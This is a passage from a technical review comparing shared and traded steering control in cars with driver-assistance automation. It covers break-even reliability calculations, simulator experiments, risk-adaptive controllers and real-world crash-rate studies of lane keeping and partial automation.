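- weak guidance: 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 = 228 collisions

With guidance, almost all collisions happen while the automation is working correctly. Weak guidance prevents about six collisions in the ten cases where the automation is wrong, but 224 collisions happen in the 990 cases where the automation is right.

The same calculation works for any pair of systems. Let R be the automation's reliability, the proportion of emergencies in which it acts correctly. Let t1 and s1 be the chances of a collision with traded and shared control when the automation works, and t0 and s0 the chances when it errs. Then:

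traded collisions = R × t1 + (1 − R) × t0

shared collisions = R × s1 + (1 − R) × s0

Traded control is safer if what it gains when the automation works outweighs what it loses when the automation errs:

R × (s1 − t1) > (1 − R) × (t0 − s0)

If shared control is worse when the automation works (s1 > t1) and better when it errs (t0 > s0), this is true whenever

R > (t0 − s0) / ((t0 − s0) + (s1 − t1))

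The break-even reliability is 73% for both strong guidance, 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.047), and weak guidance, 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.227). Weak guidance corrects five times as many errors as strong guidance but also spoils about five times as many correct manoeuvres, so the ratio hardly changes.

| Reliability | Decoupled | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
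| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 60% | 400 | 378 | 286 |

De Winter's claim that automation still has the fewest collisions at 75% reliability is correct, but the margin is small, with 250 collisions against 254 and 264 for the other two designs. Strong guidance is not the safest of the three at any reliability. Disconnecting the driver is safest above about 73%, and a motor the driver can overrule is safest below that.

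The thresholds are much less certain than they look. When the automation steered wrongly, only one more driver avoided a collision with strong guidance than with decoupled steering. If that driver had crashed too, strong guidance would have had no advantage at any reliability. If one more driver had avoided a collision, the threshold would have been 84%. The thresholds also depend on the type of error. They are 84% for strong guidance and 69% for weak guidance when calculated from the trials in which the automation did nothing.

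At high reliability, the formula can favour shared control over traded control. In *Who's the Boss?*, drivers sharing control hit 4 of the 264 obstacles that the automation could detect, and autopilot drivers hit 9. Of the 66 obstacles that the automation missed, drivers sharing control hit 2 and autopilot drivers hit 1. Here s1 is smaller than t1 and s0 is larger than t0, so shared control would become safer than traded control as reliability rises. Such small differences may be due to chance, and the driver could not see a quarter of the obstacles that the automation detected. But they show that de Winter's result depends on disconnecting the driver in an emergency that leaves about one second to act.

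### How complexity changes the balance

In this calculation, a harder environment first makes the automation less reliable. Heavy rain, a parked van or a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb can make the automation miss an obstacle or choose the wrong way round it. Emergency steering is harder to automate than emergency braking because the system must also check that the space beside the obstacle is free.

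Even if the automation's reliability dropped from 99% on an empty road to 80% in a city, decoupled steering would still lead to the fewest collisions, with 200 per 1,000 emergencies compared with 213 and 256 for the other two arrangements. Shared control becomes safer than decoupled steering only when the automation is wrong in more than a quarter of emergencies, and a manufacturer would be unlikely to sell such an unreliable system.

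But complexity also affects the four collision probabilities, and therefore the threshold. The following changes are hypothetical, and each is applied separately to the results for wrong steering.

| Change | Break-even reliability, strong guidance | Break-even reliability, weak guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Drivers spoil twice as many correct manoeuvres | 57% | 58% |
| Drivers correct half as many errors | 57% | 58% |
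| Wrong steering leads to half as many collisions | 57% | 58% |
| The working decoupled system has collisions in 3% of emergencies | 88% | 76% |

Drivers who are overloaded by traffic may resist correct manoeuvres more often and correct wrong ones less often. Both changes would lower the reliability above which traded control is safer than shared control. This would count against the theory that harder roads favour shared control.

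Other effects of complexity support the theory. A wrong swerve may be harmless on an empty road but will probably cause a collision in dense traffic, so the threshold is higher in traffic. A correct response to one danger can also lead the car into another. In Michigan, the automation moved the car almost to the middle of the oncoming lane, and its perfect record depended on that lane being free. If it sometimes hit a cyclist there whom an alert driver could have avoided, t1 would rise more than s1, and the threshold would rise too.

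Shared control is therefore safer on harder roads only if the automation's reliability falls below a threshold, which may also rise or fall as driving gets harder. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the traffic, so they cannot show whether reliability would fall below that threshold.

### Swerving when nothing is wrong

The calculation for 1,000 emergencies has a more serious flaw than its small samples. De Winter counts the wrong steering as a failure in an emergency, but in the experiment the lane was clear and the automation itself created the emergency. Such false interventions can happen at any time in ordinary driving, and a reliability of 99% in emergencies doesn't measure how often they occur.

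They need a term of their own. Let n be the number of false interventions over the distance in which 1,000 real emergencies occur, and f the chance that one of them ends in a collision:

collisions = 1,000 × (R × collision chance when it works + (1 − R) × collision chance when it does nothing) + n × f

Combining 99% reliability with the results for automation that did nothing gives about 8 collisions from the emergencies alone with decoupled steering, 51 with strong guidance and 227 with weak guidance. The trials with wrong steering give f values of 1, 0.875 and 0.375, respectively. Decoupled steering therefore remains the safest of the three until n reaches about 350, or roughly one dangerous false intervention for every three real emergencies.

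This margin is smaller than it sounds because real emergencies are rare. If a driver needed emergency steering once in 500,000 km, one false intervention every 1.4 million km would cancel the advantage. If only one in ten false swerves met oncoming traffic, it would take one false intervention every 140,000 km. These distances are only illustrations, but they show why a system that constantly monitors the road needs an extremely low rate of false alarms.

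Even that limit is too lenient, because it compares the three systems only with one another, and the safest of them can still be worse than no support. With 350 false interventions, each system would have almost 360 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. If drivers without support hit 21% of obstacles, as they did in Mulder and Abbink's experiment, they would have about 210 collisions and no false interventions. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different obstacles.

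The calculation also does not account for how unfamiliar a real emergency is. Participants in Michigan encountered ten obstacles during training and the drives that followed, and the automation steered or tried to steer them past each one. A driver on the road might feel such an intervention once in several years. The German drivers, who had no warning, cancelled almost all of the motor's help when their wheel stayed connected. For them, s1 was 100%, compared with 5% and 23% in Michigan.

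Collisions also differ in severity. Hitting an obstacle in one's own lane is usually less serious than hitting an oncoming car head-on, and wrong steering led into the opposite lane. Neither the participants in Michigan nor the automation could brake. A car that immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared from 17 metres away would still hit the obstacle, but at about 23 km/h instead of 60. Braking could therefore make some of the collisions that steering would avoid much less harmful, without sending the car into another lane.

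Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a motor that steers stiffly when the automation's confidence is high and weakly when it is low. The figures for wrong steering suggest that this would combine the low collision rate of strong guidance in clear cases with the easier correction of weak guidance in doubtful ones. It would help only if the automation's confidence fell when it was wrong. If the system mistook a shadow for a pedestrian with high confidence, it would swerve with full force, and the driver would again be unable to stop the swerve.

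## Experiments in harder traffic, and systems that adjust control to risk

A test of the theory must compare shared and traded control on both easy and hard roads. Neither the emergency-steering experiments nor George and colleagues' drives past motorcyclists did this. One overtaking experiment comes closer, because its drivers met oncoming cars at several distances with two forms of control, but the published results are not broken down by distance. Other researchers have tested shared control in a single demanding situation, or have varied the traffic but used a different kind of automation.

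### Overtaking with oncoming traffic

In *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022) had 13 people drive behind a slow lorry on a simulated two-way road. They told participants to cover as much distance as possible without an accident, which meant overtaking. The lorry hid the opposite lane from the automation's sensors, so the driver had to decide when to pull out. In some attempts the opposite lane stayed empty, while in others an oncoming car appeared far away, at a middle distance that left no time to pass, or so close that the driver had to swerve back at once.

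Each person drove for about ten minutes with each of two systems. One imitated commercial Level 2 autopilots. It switched off when the driver applied more than 3 newton-metres to the wheel, gave no help during overtaking, and came back on only when the driver pressed a button. The other, a shared-control "co-pilot", released the steering only if its view was clear enough and there was enough time to pass. When an oncoming car came close, the motor pulled the wheel back towards the right-hand lane, with more force as the risk grew. Once the driver had returned to the lane, the system resumed lane centring by itself.

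| Measure | Autopilot | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Near misses (time to collision below 0.5 seconds) | 7 | 1 |
| Attempts with a shortest time to collision of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | Almost 20% | About 2% |
| Attempts that stayed above 1.5 seconds | About 77% | About 97% |
| Aborted attempts in which the car left its lane | Almost 70% | 48% |
| Overshoots when returning to the lane after passing | 6 | 0 |

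The difference in near misses is large for such a small experiment, but the two systems differed in more than how they combined steering inputs. Drivers who overtook with the autopilot steered alone, as in manual driving, whereas the co-pilot could steer away from an oncoming car. A traded system could also do that by taking over the steering completely when a collision was near. The results therefore show that help during overtaking is valuable, but not that driver and automation must share control for it to work. Even the co-pilot hardly shared control at the highest risk, because its motor could overpower the driver.

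Both crashes happened after the driver had passed the lorry but had not kept up enough speed to finish overtaking in time, and steering help could not correct the lack of speed. Marcano and colleagues report no significance tests for the safety results, and they did not stage any errors by the co-pilot.

The researchers separate the results by whether drivers completed or aborted the attempt, not by distance. Separate results for each distance would show whether the co-pilot's advantage grew as the situation became harder. Comparing completed and aborted attempts cannot show this, because the co-pilot influenced which attempts drivers aborted.

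### Swerving away from a motorcycle

Several of the same researchers then tested a manoeuvre that leaves even less time. In *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024) had 24 people drive at 90 km/h on a simulated two-way road. Occasionally, a motorcyclist hidden behind an oncoming car pulled out to overtake it and rode straight at the participant. The automation steered towards the right-hand edge of the lane with a maximum torque of 3, 6 or 12 newton-metres.

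Participants watched the road in some drives and solved "find the differences" puzzles in others, using a touchscreen with their right hand while keeping their left hand on the wheel. The researchers counted an outcome as safe if the car missed the motorcycle by at least 20 centimetres and stayed on the road. They also ran the automation with nobody at the wheel.

| Maximum torque | Safe, attentive driver | Safe, distracted driver | Automation alone |
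|---|---|---|---|
| 3 newton-metres | 46% | 1% | No crashes, but a near miss every time |
| 6 newton-metres | About 63% | 30% | Safe every time |
| 12 newton-metres | 72% | 51% | Safe every time |

Attentive drivers helped only with the weakest motor, where they turned almost half of what would have been near misses into safe passes. With the stronger motors, the automation did better alone. Distracted drivers made the outcome worse at every motor strength. With the weakest motor, the automation never hit a motorcycle when it steered alone, but 82% of encounters ended in a crash when a distracted driver held the wheel. These drivers were looking at a puzzle and had no reason to oppose the manoeuvre, so the passive stiffness of one arm may have been enough to hold the wheel back.

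The comparison by Sarabia and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that even the weakest motor was much better than no help. Without help, no participant got through a whole drive with six dangerous encounters without losing control, but the percentages for the assisted drives count each encounter separately. With the weakest motor, attentive drivers avoided the motorcyclist safely in 46% of encounters. At that rate, a driver has only about a 1% chance of avoiding six in a row, and probably none of 24 such drivers would manage it. Unassisted drivers could therefore have done just as well in each encounter.

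The automation made no errors in this experiment, so the results cover only the half of the break-even calculation for emergency steering in which the automation is correct. They agree with the Michigan results, in which drivers holding a connected wheel hindered correct manoeuvres. Sarabia and colleagues suggest steer-by-wire as a remedy, since it would let the front wheels turn without jerking the steering wheel. Participants liked the 12 newton-metre version least and were most satisfied with the 6 newton-metre one, although it led to fewer safe outcomes.

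Distraction differs from environmental complexity, but busy traffic can also take a driver's attention away from a hazard. If it has the same effect as the puzzles, gentle steering forces would lose most of their value in the surroundings where, according to the theory, shared control should work best. However, the comparison between attentive and distracted drivers is somewhat confounded, because the car centred itself in the lane during the distracted drives but only kept the driver from leaving the lane during the attentive ones.

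### Remote driving between barrels

The largest reported benefit of shared control among these experiments comes from a test of a remotely driven vehicle. In *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Anderson (2013) had 20 people steer a small, unoccupied utility vehicle among 35 barrels on a grass field. They sat in a nearby building and watched video that arrived half a second late and sometimes froze for up to two seconds. The three fastest and most careful drivers won gift certificates.

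A computer on the vehicle mixed the operator's steering command with its own and gave its own command more weight as the danger increased. Anderson compared this shared control with unassisted driving, testing both with and without extra feedback. With feedback, operators saw the safe corridor on the screen and, when control was shared, also felt their wheel turn. The results came from 960 of the 1,200 runs, and the rest were practice.

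| Measure | Unassisted steering | Shared steering |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels knocked over per run | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Average speed | 1.36 m/s | 1.72 m/s |
| Time to complete the course | 47.0 s | 35.4 s |
| Reaction time in a second task | 0.78 s | 0.69 s |

The thesis highlights a 78% reduction in collisions with the complete system, including feedback, compared with no help. Sharing control accounts for most of the reduction. It cut collisions by more than 72% when averaged over runs with and without feedback, while feedback made no significant difference. The computer held 43% of the steering authority on average, yet operators reported feeling 12% more in control.

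These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in ordinary cars. The operators saw the barrels late and through a camera, while the computer measured them with a laser scanner. Much of the improvement may come from this difference, which is far smaller for a driver looking through a windscreen. The vehicle also moved at a brisk walking pace among stationary objects. The operator's wheel had no mechanical link to the vehicle, so gripping it could not hold back the computer's steering, as the distracted drivers' hands seem to have done in the motorcycle experiment.

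The results apply more directly to people who steer driverless vehicles from a control room, and perhaps to drivers in thick fog whose car has radar. Even in these cases, they provide no comparison of shared and traded control, because Anderson did not test a version in which the operator and computer took turns.

### Varying the traffic with other kinds of automation

Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, varied the difficulty of the traffic, but with automation that controls only speed. In a simulator, 29 people drove the same eight-minute route through a small town and along a motorway six times. The route had 37 other vehicles at the lowest level of complexity, 80 at the middle level, and 80 plus three sets of roadworks at the highest. In half the drives, participants also had to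 add two-digit numbers aloud. They could switch adaptive cruise control on and off whenever they liked.

The table gives averages for the drives without mental arithmetic. Lane wander is the standard deviation of lane position.

| Complexity | Time with cruise control on | Lane wander, off | Lane wander, on | "Complicated to drive safely", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51.6% | 0.67 m | 0.51 m | 2.6 |
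| Medium | 50.3% | 0.86 m | 0.61 m | 3.3 |
| High | 43.3% | 0.69 m | 0.60 m | 3.4 |

Drivers used cruise control less at the highest level of difficulty than at the lowest, whether or not they were doing arithmetic. They kept their lane more steadily with cruise control on at the low and medium levels, but the difference was not significant at the highest. This looks like the falling curve for traded control, in which automation helps less as driving gets harder.

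That reading is doubtful because drivers said they used cruise control mainly on the motorway and avoided it in town, so the comparison between "on" and "off" is partly a comparison between a motorway and town streets. The simulated car was also unusual in that the brake pedal did nothing while cruise control was active. Drivers had to press a button first, which may have discouraged them from using cruise control in heavy traffic. Even the hardest traffic was not very demanding, since participants rated it slightly below the middle of the scale when they had no arithmetic to do.

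Drivers adjust automation to the traffic themselves, as they also did in the AAA Foundation's study, and this is the most useful finding for shared control. Halin and colleagues counted three or four activations in a typical eight-minute drive. A shared system designed for dense traffic can help only if drivers leave it on in dense traffic.

Traffic also varied in a simulator study of Level 3 automation, in which the driver need not watch the road until the car signals the driver to take over. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a project summary, describes the experiment, which was led by Camila Correa-Julian of the University of California, Los Angeles. Its 72 participants had to take over with or without a warning, in simpler or more complex traffic. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one.

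Complex traffic increased mental workload and made steering more variable. According to the summary, these effects often outweighed the benefit of a warning. The summary does not give collision rates for each level of traffic, so the size of the effect is unclear. More than 70% of participants reported high mental demand during take-overs.

This supports part of the theory, that trading control becomes riskier when traffic is complex and notice is short. It does not show that sharing control would be safer in the same traffic. Drivers who were already steering would have noticed more, but the workload would have affected them too. Warnings had such a large effect that, in future comparisons, they could easily account for the whole difference between two forms of control if only one of them warns the driver.

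### How a controller turns risk into authority

The overtaking co-pilot and the remote-driving system both changed the automation's authority from moment to moment. The controller in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) does this when the automation partly fails, for example because of a faulty steering motor. It repeats the following steps 20 times a second.

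1. It predicts where the car will be in half a second if it goes on turning and accelerating as it is now.
2. It marks out a safe area between the road edges and the surrounding vehicles, and measures how far the predicted position is from the edge of that area. This gives a sideways risk between 0 and 1.
3. It calculates a second risk between 0 and 1 from the distances and speed differences to nearby vehicles. In lane keeping, the vehicle directly ahead counts for 70% of this risk.
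4. It converts the two risks into a maximum authority for the automation. The authority is close to 1 when both risks are small and falls when either of them grows.
5. If the faulty steering is too strong or goes the wrong way, the controller replaces it with a reduced version of the steering that the software had intended. The driver has to add the rest.

The sideways risk depends on the distance to the edge of the safe area, in metres:

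sideways risk = exp(−distance²)

The risk is 0.37 at one metre, 0.78 at half a metre, and 1 at the edge. The controller sets it to zero beyond 1.8 metres.

The fourth step uses fuzzy logic, a method that works with overlapping categories such as "small" and "medium" where a simpler rule would have one sharp threshold. A risk can count as partly small and partly medium, so the authority changes gradually as the risk moves from one category to the next. In the last step, the two contributions add up:

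total steering = authority × intended steering + driver's steering

If the software calculates that the front wheels should turn by 5° and its authority has fallen to 0.4, it contributes 2° and the driver must supply the other 3°.

Even with gradual categories, the authority can drop within a twentieth of a second if another car suddenly cuts in and the risk jumps. Huang and colleagues set no separate limit on such changes, but Marcano and colleagues limit how fast the torque may change in the overtaking co-pilot. The co-pilot's authority is the largest torque that its motor may apply. According to their equations, the torque can grow each second by at most twice the authority, so the motor needs at least half a second to go from no force to full force, however high the authority is. A stiffer motor can make the wheel oscillate, so the co-pilot also increases the damping, which resists fast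 movements of the wheel, as its authority rises.

Anderson's system also had to avoid switching control rapidly back and forth between operator and computer, which could happen if the danger hovered around the level at which the computer took over. The system therefore used two levels. Once the computer had taken full control, the operator got none back until the danger fell clearly below the level that triggered the takeover. Engineers call this gap between the two levels hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

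### A driver who is never surprised

In Huang and colleagues' main test, a fault gradually added about 17° to the angle of the front wheels. The simulated car stayed in its lane because the controller limited the faulty steering and a computer model of a driver corrected the rest. The researchers had fitted this model to five people who each made 20 planned lane changes. In the test, it always steered toward the correct angle with a lag of 0.2 seconds, and it did not include the effects of surprise, distraction or uncertainty about what had gone wrong.

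A rough calculation shows how much depends on that lag. Take a bend with a radius of 60 metres and a speed of 12 metres per second, the values from another of their tests, and suppose that a steering fault makes the controller cut the automation's authority to 0.2. Staying in the bend requires a sideways acceleration of 12² / 60 = 2.4 metres per second squared, and the automation now provides only a fifth of it. Until the driver reacts, the car drifts outwards by about

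½ × 0.8 × 2.4 × time²

| Time before the driver reacts | Drift towards the outside of the bend |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.04 m |
| 1 second | 0.96 m |
| 2 seconds | 3.8 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide that started in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane is crossing the lane marking after one second and has left the lane completely after two. In van Dintel's motorway experiment, drivers who had five seconds' notice took about two seconds to respond. A driver who is already steering may respond much faster, but this would have to be tested with people.

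The controller also depends on the software's intended steering still being correct, so it handles faults in carrying out a plan much better than faults in perception. This is reasonable if a motor or an electronic part has failed. But if the automation has failed to detect a motorcyclist, the intended steering is wrong too. The safe area would then extend straight through the motorcycle, the estimated risk would stay low, and the automation would keep its full authority.

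### Authority that depends on the driver's ability

Authority can also follow the driver's condition. Sun, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Considering Driving Capability and Styles*, rate how well a person is driving at the moment on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The rating combines skill, driving style and temporary states such as fatigue, and the system works it out from how the person uses the pedals and the steering wheel. It then sets the driver's share of control:

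driver's share = 0.25 × rating − 0.25

A driver rated 1 has no control, a driver rated 3 shares control equally with the automation, and a driver rated 5 has full control. The automation also adapts to whether the driver tends to be cautious, moderate or aggressive, so that the two conflict less often.

Sun and colleagues tested the system in a simulator and in a real automated car, and report that it performed better than either people or automation alone, including in complex scenarios. But their measure of performance combines safety, workload and comfort, and the safety part comes from the same capability rating that sets the driver's share of control. The measure doesn't count crashes or near misses, so a higher score does not show that the system prevents collisions.

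The formula also leaves out how well the automation is doing. If a tired driver gets a rating of 1 and the automation misses an obstacle, the driver can see the danger but cannot steer away from it. Conversely, an excellent driver gets no help with a rare mistake. To divide control sensibly, a system would have to compare the driver's ability with the automation's in the current situation.

### Giving the driver control or taking it away

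The controllers respond to rising risk in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues give the driver more authority, because they take the risk as a sign that the automation is failing. Anderson's system gives the computer more authority, on the assumption that the operator is making a mistake. The overtaking co-pilot also gives the computer more authority when an oncoming car is close, but lets the driver steer freely if the opposite lane is clear for long enough.

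Each approach is right for the cause of danger it was designed for. The table sets out what would probably happen for other causes.

| Why the risk is rising | More authority for the driver | More authority for the automation |
|---|---|---|
| The steering motor is faulty and the driver is watching | The driver can correct the fault | The fault has a greater effect |
| The driver is distracted and the automation is working | Nobody may steer in time | The automation can avoid the danger |
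| The automation reacts to an obstacle that isn't there | The driver can keep the car straight | The car swerves for no reason |
| Dense traffic is stretching both of them | The driver gets more work at the worst moment | More depends on automation that may be wrong |

A controller cannot distinguish these cases using a single number for risk. It would also need separate evidence about whether the driver is paying attention and whether the automation is working properly.

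Halin and colleagues' *DEV* framework, named after driver, environment and vehicle, would use such evidence. It combines the index of environmental complexity with one for how involved the driver is and one for how much of the driving the vehicle is doing. The car would estimate risk from all three and keep adjusting its level of automation. The framework is a proposal for organising research, and engineers could not yet build a controller from it. The complexity index still has no formula, and the framework does not settle when automation should take over and when it should involve the driver more, which Halin and colleagues call a key challenge in their cruise-control study.

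The greatest danger arises when a controller hands over the steering because a situation has become too hard for it. The situation is often hard for the driver too, who must now handle the traffic while adjusting to a change in how the car steers. Correa-Julian's results suggest that a warning may not make up for this in complex traffic. Shared control makes the change easier mainly for drivers who have been steering all along rather than just holding the wheel.

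Controllers that respond to immediate risk also alert the driver late, since one that looks half a second ahead can give no more than half a second's notice. Environmental complexity often changes more slowly, and a map can show a junction or roadworks long before the car reaches them. It would therefore make sense to involve the driver early, based on the road ahead, and to be much more reluctant to shift control to the driver once a collision is close. In the last second, the emergency-steering results favour giving control to the automation, provided that it is reliable enough. None of the controllers described here combines these two rules, so we don't know whether drivers would cope with them.

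Changing the speed may matter more than changing who steers. Marcano and colleagues recommend adding speed control to their co-pilot, because both crashes in their experiment came from drivers passing the lorry too slowly. Anderson attributes some of the remaining barrel collisions to operators driving too fast for the computer to steer in time. Except during an overtake, a car that slows down as soon as the risk rises gives whoever is steering more time.

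## Crash rates of cars with lane keeping and partial automation

Lane keeping assistance is the most widespread form of shared steering. In the newest large US studies, cars that have it are in about 5% fewer run-off-road crashes than similar cars without it, and about 9% fewer that injure someone. These estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the federal road-safety agency NHTSA pool their data. It is much less certain whether cars that steer continuously have even fewer crashes.

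### Nine manufacturers' cars

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers to police crash reports from 16 states. PARTS's later *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same records to separate crashes by injury. The table gives its estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, of how much each set of features reduced crashes in which a single car left the road.

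| Lane features | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping assistance | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

A system that steers seems to do better than one that only warns, but the intervals overlap. Adding lane centring made no measurable difference. This fits the simulator experiment by Melman and colleagues, in which guidance near the lane edge kept drivers in their lane almost as well as continuous guidance. The support is weak because lane centring works only when the driver switches it on, and PARTS had data only on which features each car had when it left the factory. The result may mean lane centring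 adds little, or that drivers seldom used it.

Automatic emergency braking had a far larger effect. It reduced by 49% the number of crashes in which the car hit the one ahead. The reduction was 55% for such crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but only 42% for serious and fatal ones, perhaps because many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

### Counting crashes without counting miles

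PARTS did not know how far each car had travelled, so it estimated how much each group of cars was on the road from how often other drivers hit them from behind. This method, called quasi-induced exposure, can substitute for mileage because lane keeping assistance should not affect that kind of crash.

In the January 2025 study, cars with all three lane features ran off the road 17,819 times and were struck from behind 131,119 times. For cars with none of these features, the counts were 133,761 and 586,899. The unadjusted ratio is therefore

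(17,819 / 131,119) / (133,761 / 586,899) = 0.60

This is a 40% reduction before adjustment for other differences between the cars and their drivers. Newer cars are more likely to have the features, and they differ from older cars in other ways, as do their drivers. PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and model year, the weather, the road and several other factors. The table compares the unadjusted reductions, calculated from the published counts, with PARTS's adjusted estimates.

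| Feature | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning only | 8% | 2% |
| With lane keeping assistance | 32% | 5% |
| With lane keeping assistance and lane centring | 40% | 4% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 58% | 49% |

The adjustment removes most of the apparent benefit of the lane features but only a small part of the benefit of emergency braking. If it missed even a modest difference between the groups, the true effect of lane keeping assistance could be zero or twice the estimate. The narrow confidence intervals include only chance variation, not this uncertainty. The adjustment is also hardest for cars from 2020 onwards, since few lack the features. For these years, PARTS assumed that the trend among earlier model years had continued.

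PARTS has tested the crash-based method on emergency braking. MITRE (2025), the nonprofit organisation that runs the partnership, used each vehicle's own mileage and found that cars with emergency braking were struck from behind no more often than other cars. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the research, gives a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes from mileage and data sent by the vehicles, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. The estimates are close, but a bias of two or three percentage points would matter much more for an effect of 5%.

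PARTS's newest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which these systems might work less well. Cars with all three lane features made up a larger share of road departures than expected among drivers aged 65 and over, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. On two-lane roads, 8.8% of the cars that ran off the road had all three features, compared with 14.2% of those struck from behind. On five-lane roads, the shares were closer, at 11.5% and 14.7%.

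The researchers found this puzzling, because roads with many lanes are often motorways and other main roads, where lane systems should work well. The January 2025 study had similarly found that cars with lane centring showed the smallest benefit where the speed limit was above 65 mph (105 km/h), but that difference did not reappear in the November analysis. The 2026 study compared shares of crashes, not crash rates, and did not account for differences in how or where people drove. Its result is a reason to study wide roads more closely, but it does not establish that lane centring fails there.

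### Why other estimates are higher

Earlier US studies mostly found reductions of 7% to 12% in the crashes that lane systems are meant to prevent, according to Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Some of these studies covered warnings as well as steering. In 2022, PARTS first estimated the reduction from lane keeping assistance at 8% (interval 5% to 12%). Its later estimate of 5% used nearly three times as much data, more vehicle models and a stricter adjustment for newer cars.

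The highest estimates tend to come from narrower sets of crashes or much smaller samples. Sternlund and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems*, studied injury crashes of Volvo cars in Sweden. They estimated that lane systems reduced head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes by 53% (lower limit 11%) on roads with speed limits of 70 to 120 km/h and no ice or snow. Across all speed limits and road surfaces, the estimated reduction was 30% (lower limit 6%).

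Both restrictions make sense for testing the technology, because a camera may not find lane markings under snow and many systems are inactive at town speeds. But a buyer could not expect the 53% figure to hold over a year of driving. It is also weak evidence about shared steering, because 146 of the cars with a lane system had only a warning and 11 had lane keeping assistance.

*Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist* (2022) reports an even higher figure for lane keeping assistance, 60% ± 16%. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, left this estimate and the Swedish one out of her comparison of earlier research because she thought studies with such small samples, or without controls for other differences between cars, might not apply more generally.

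Scharber's own study for NHTSA, which covered fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, found that vehicle models with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in a fatal crash in which a single car drove off the road. The interval around that estimate, 2% to 42%, includes the 12% reduction that PARTS found for serious and fatal crashes, so the two results don't conflict.

Part of the difference may come from what each study counted. Scharber excluded cars that had skidded or swerved to avoid something, since lane keeping assistance is not designed for those situations. *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* (Ali, Terranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that loss of control preceded 22% of road-departure crashes. If lane keeping assistance prevented none of those crashes and 24% of the others, the overall reduction would still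 be about 19%. This exclusion alone therefore cannot explain the gap between Scharber's result and the single-digit estimates. Lane keeping assistance may also prevent a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones, or emergency braking and other features of the same cars may account for some of the effect.

Drivers can also switch the system off, which lowers every estimate based on whether a car has it. If half of drivers did so and the system prevented 10% of crashes when on, the measured reduction would be 5%. PARTS suggests this as one reason for its low figures. The estimates may therefore understate the benefit of leaving the system on, but they are a fair guide to its effect as people use it.

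### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

Cicchino asked whether partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane keeping assistance already prevent. She studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMW and MINI cars from model years 2013–2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. Both systems combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. As with other hands-on lane centring, the results cannot be clearly classified as evidence about either shared or traded control.

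The study used police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. Unlike PARTS, Cicchino calculated crash rates per mile, using odometer readings from inspections, repairs and sales. She adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. For BMWs, she also adjusted for the model and special headlights.

She counted only crashes that partial automation could plausibly prevent:

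- Rear-end crashes in which the car being studied hit the one ahead.
- Lane-departure crashes, in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way. She left out cars that were changing lanes, merging or turning, because their drivers had probably meant to leave the lane.

The main comparison covered limited-access roads (motorways and similar roads without ordinary junctions), where drivers use these systems most. Cicchino did not analyse rear-end crashes for the BMWs, because any difference could have come from their emergency brakes. Cars with adaptive cruise control had a better emergency brake that used radar and a camera, while the brake in cars without it used radar alone.

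Nissans with only emergency braking had about half the rear-end crash rate of cars without it (rate ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.36–0.71). Lane keeping assistance alone had rate ratios of 0.89 (0.67–1.18) for Nissan and 0.91 (0.81–1.02) for BMW. Neither differs significantly from 1, but both are close to the earlier US estimates.

The next table shows what partial automation added. Each ratio compares cars that had it with cars that had only the corresponding safety system.

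| Crashes and comparison | Limited-access roads | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end, compared with emergency braking alone | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure, compared with lane keeping assistance alone | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure, compared with lane keeping assistance alone | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

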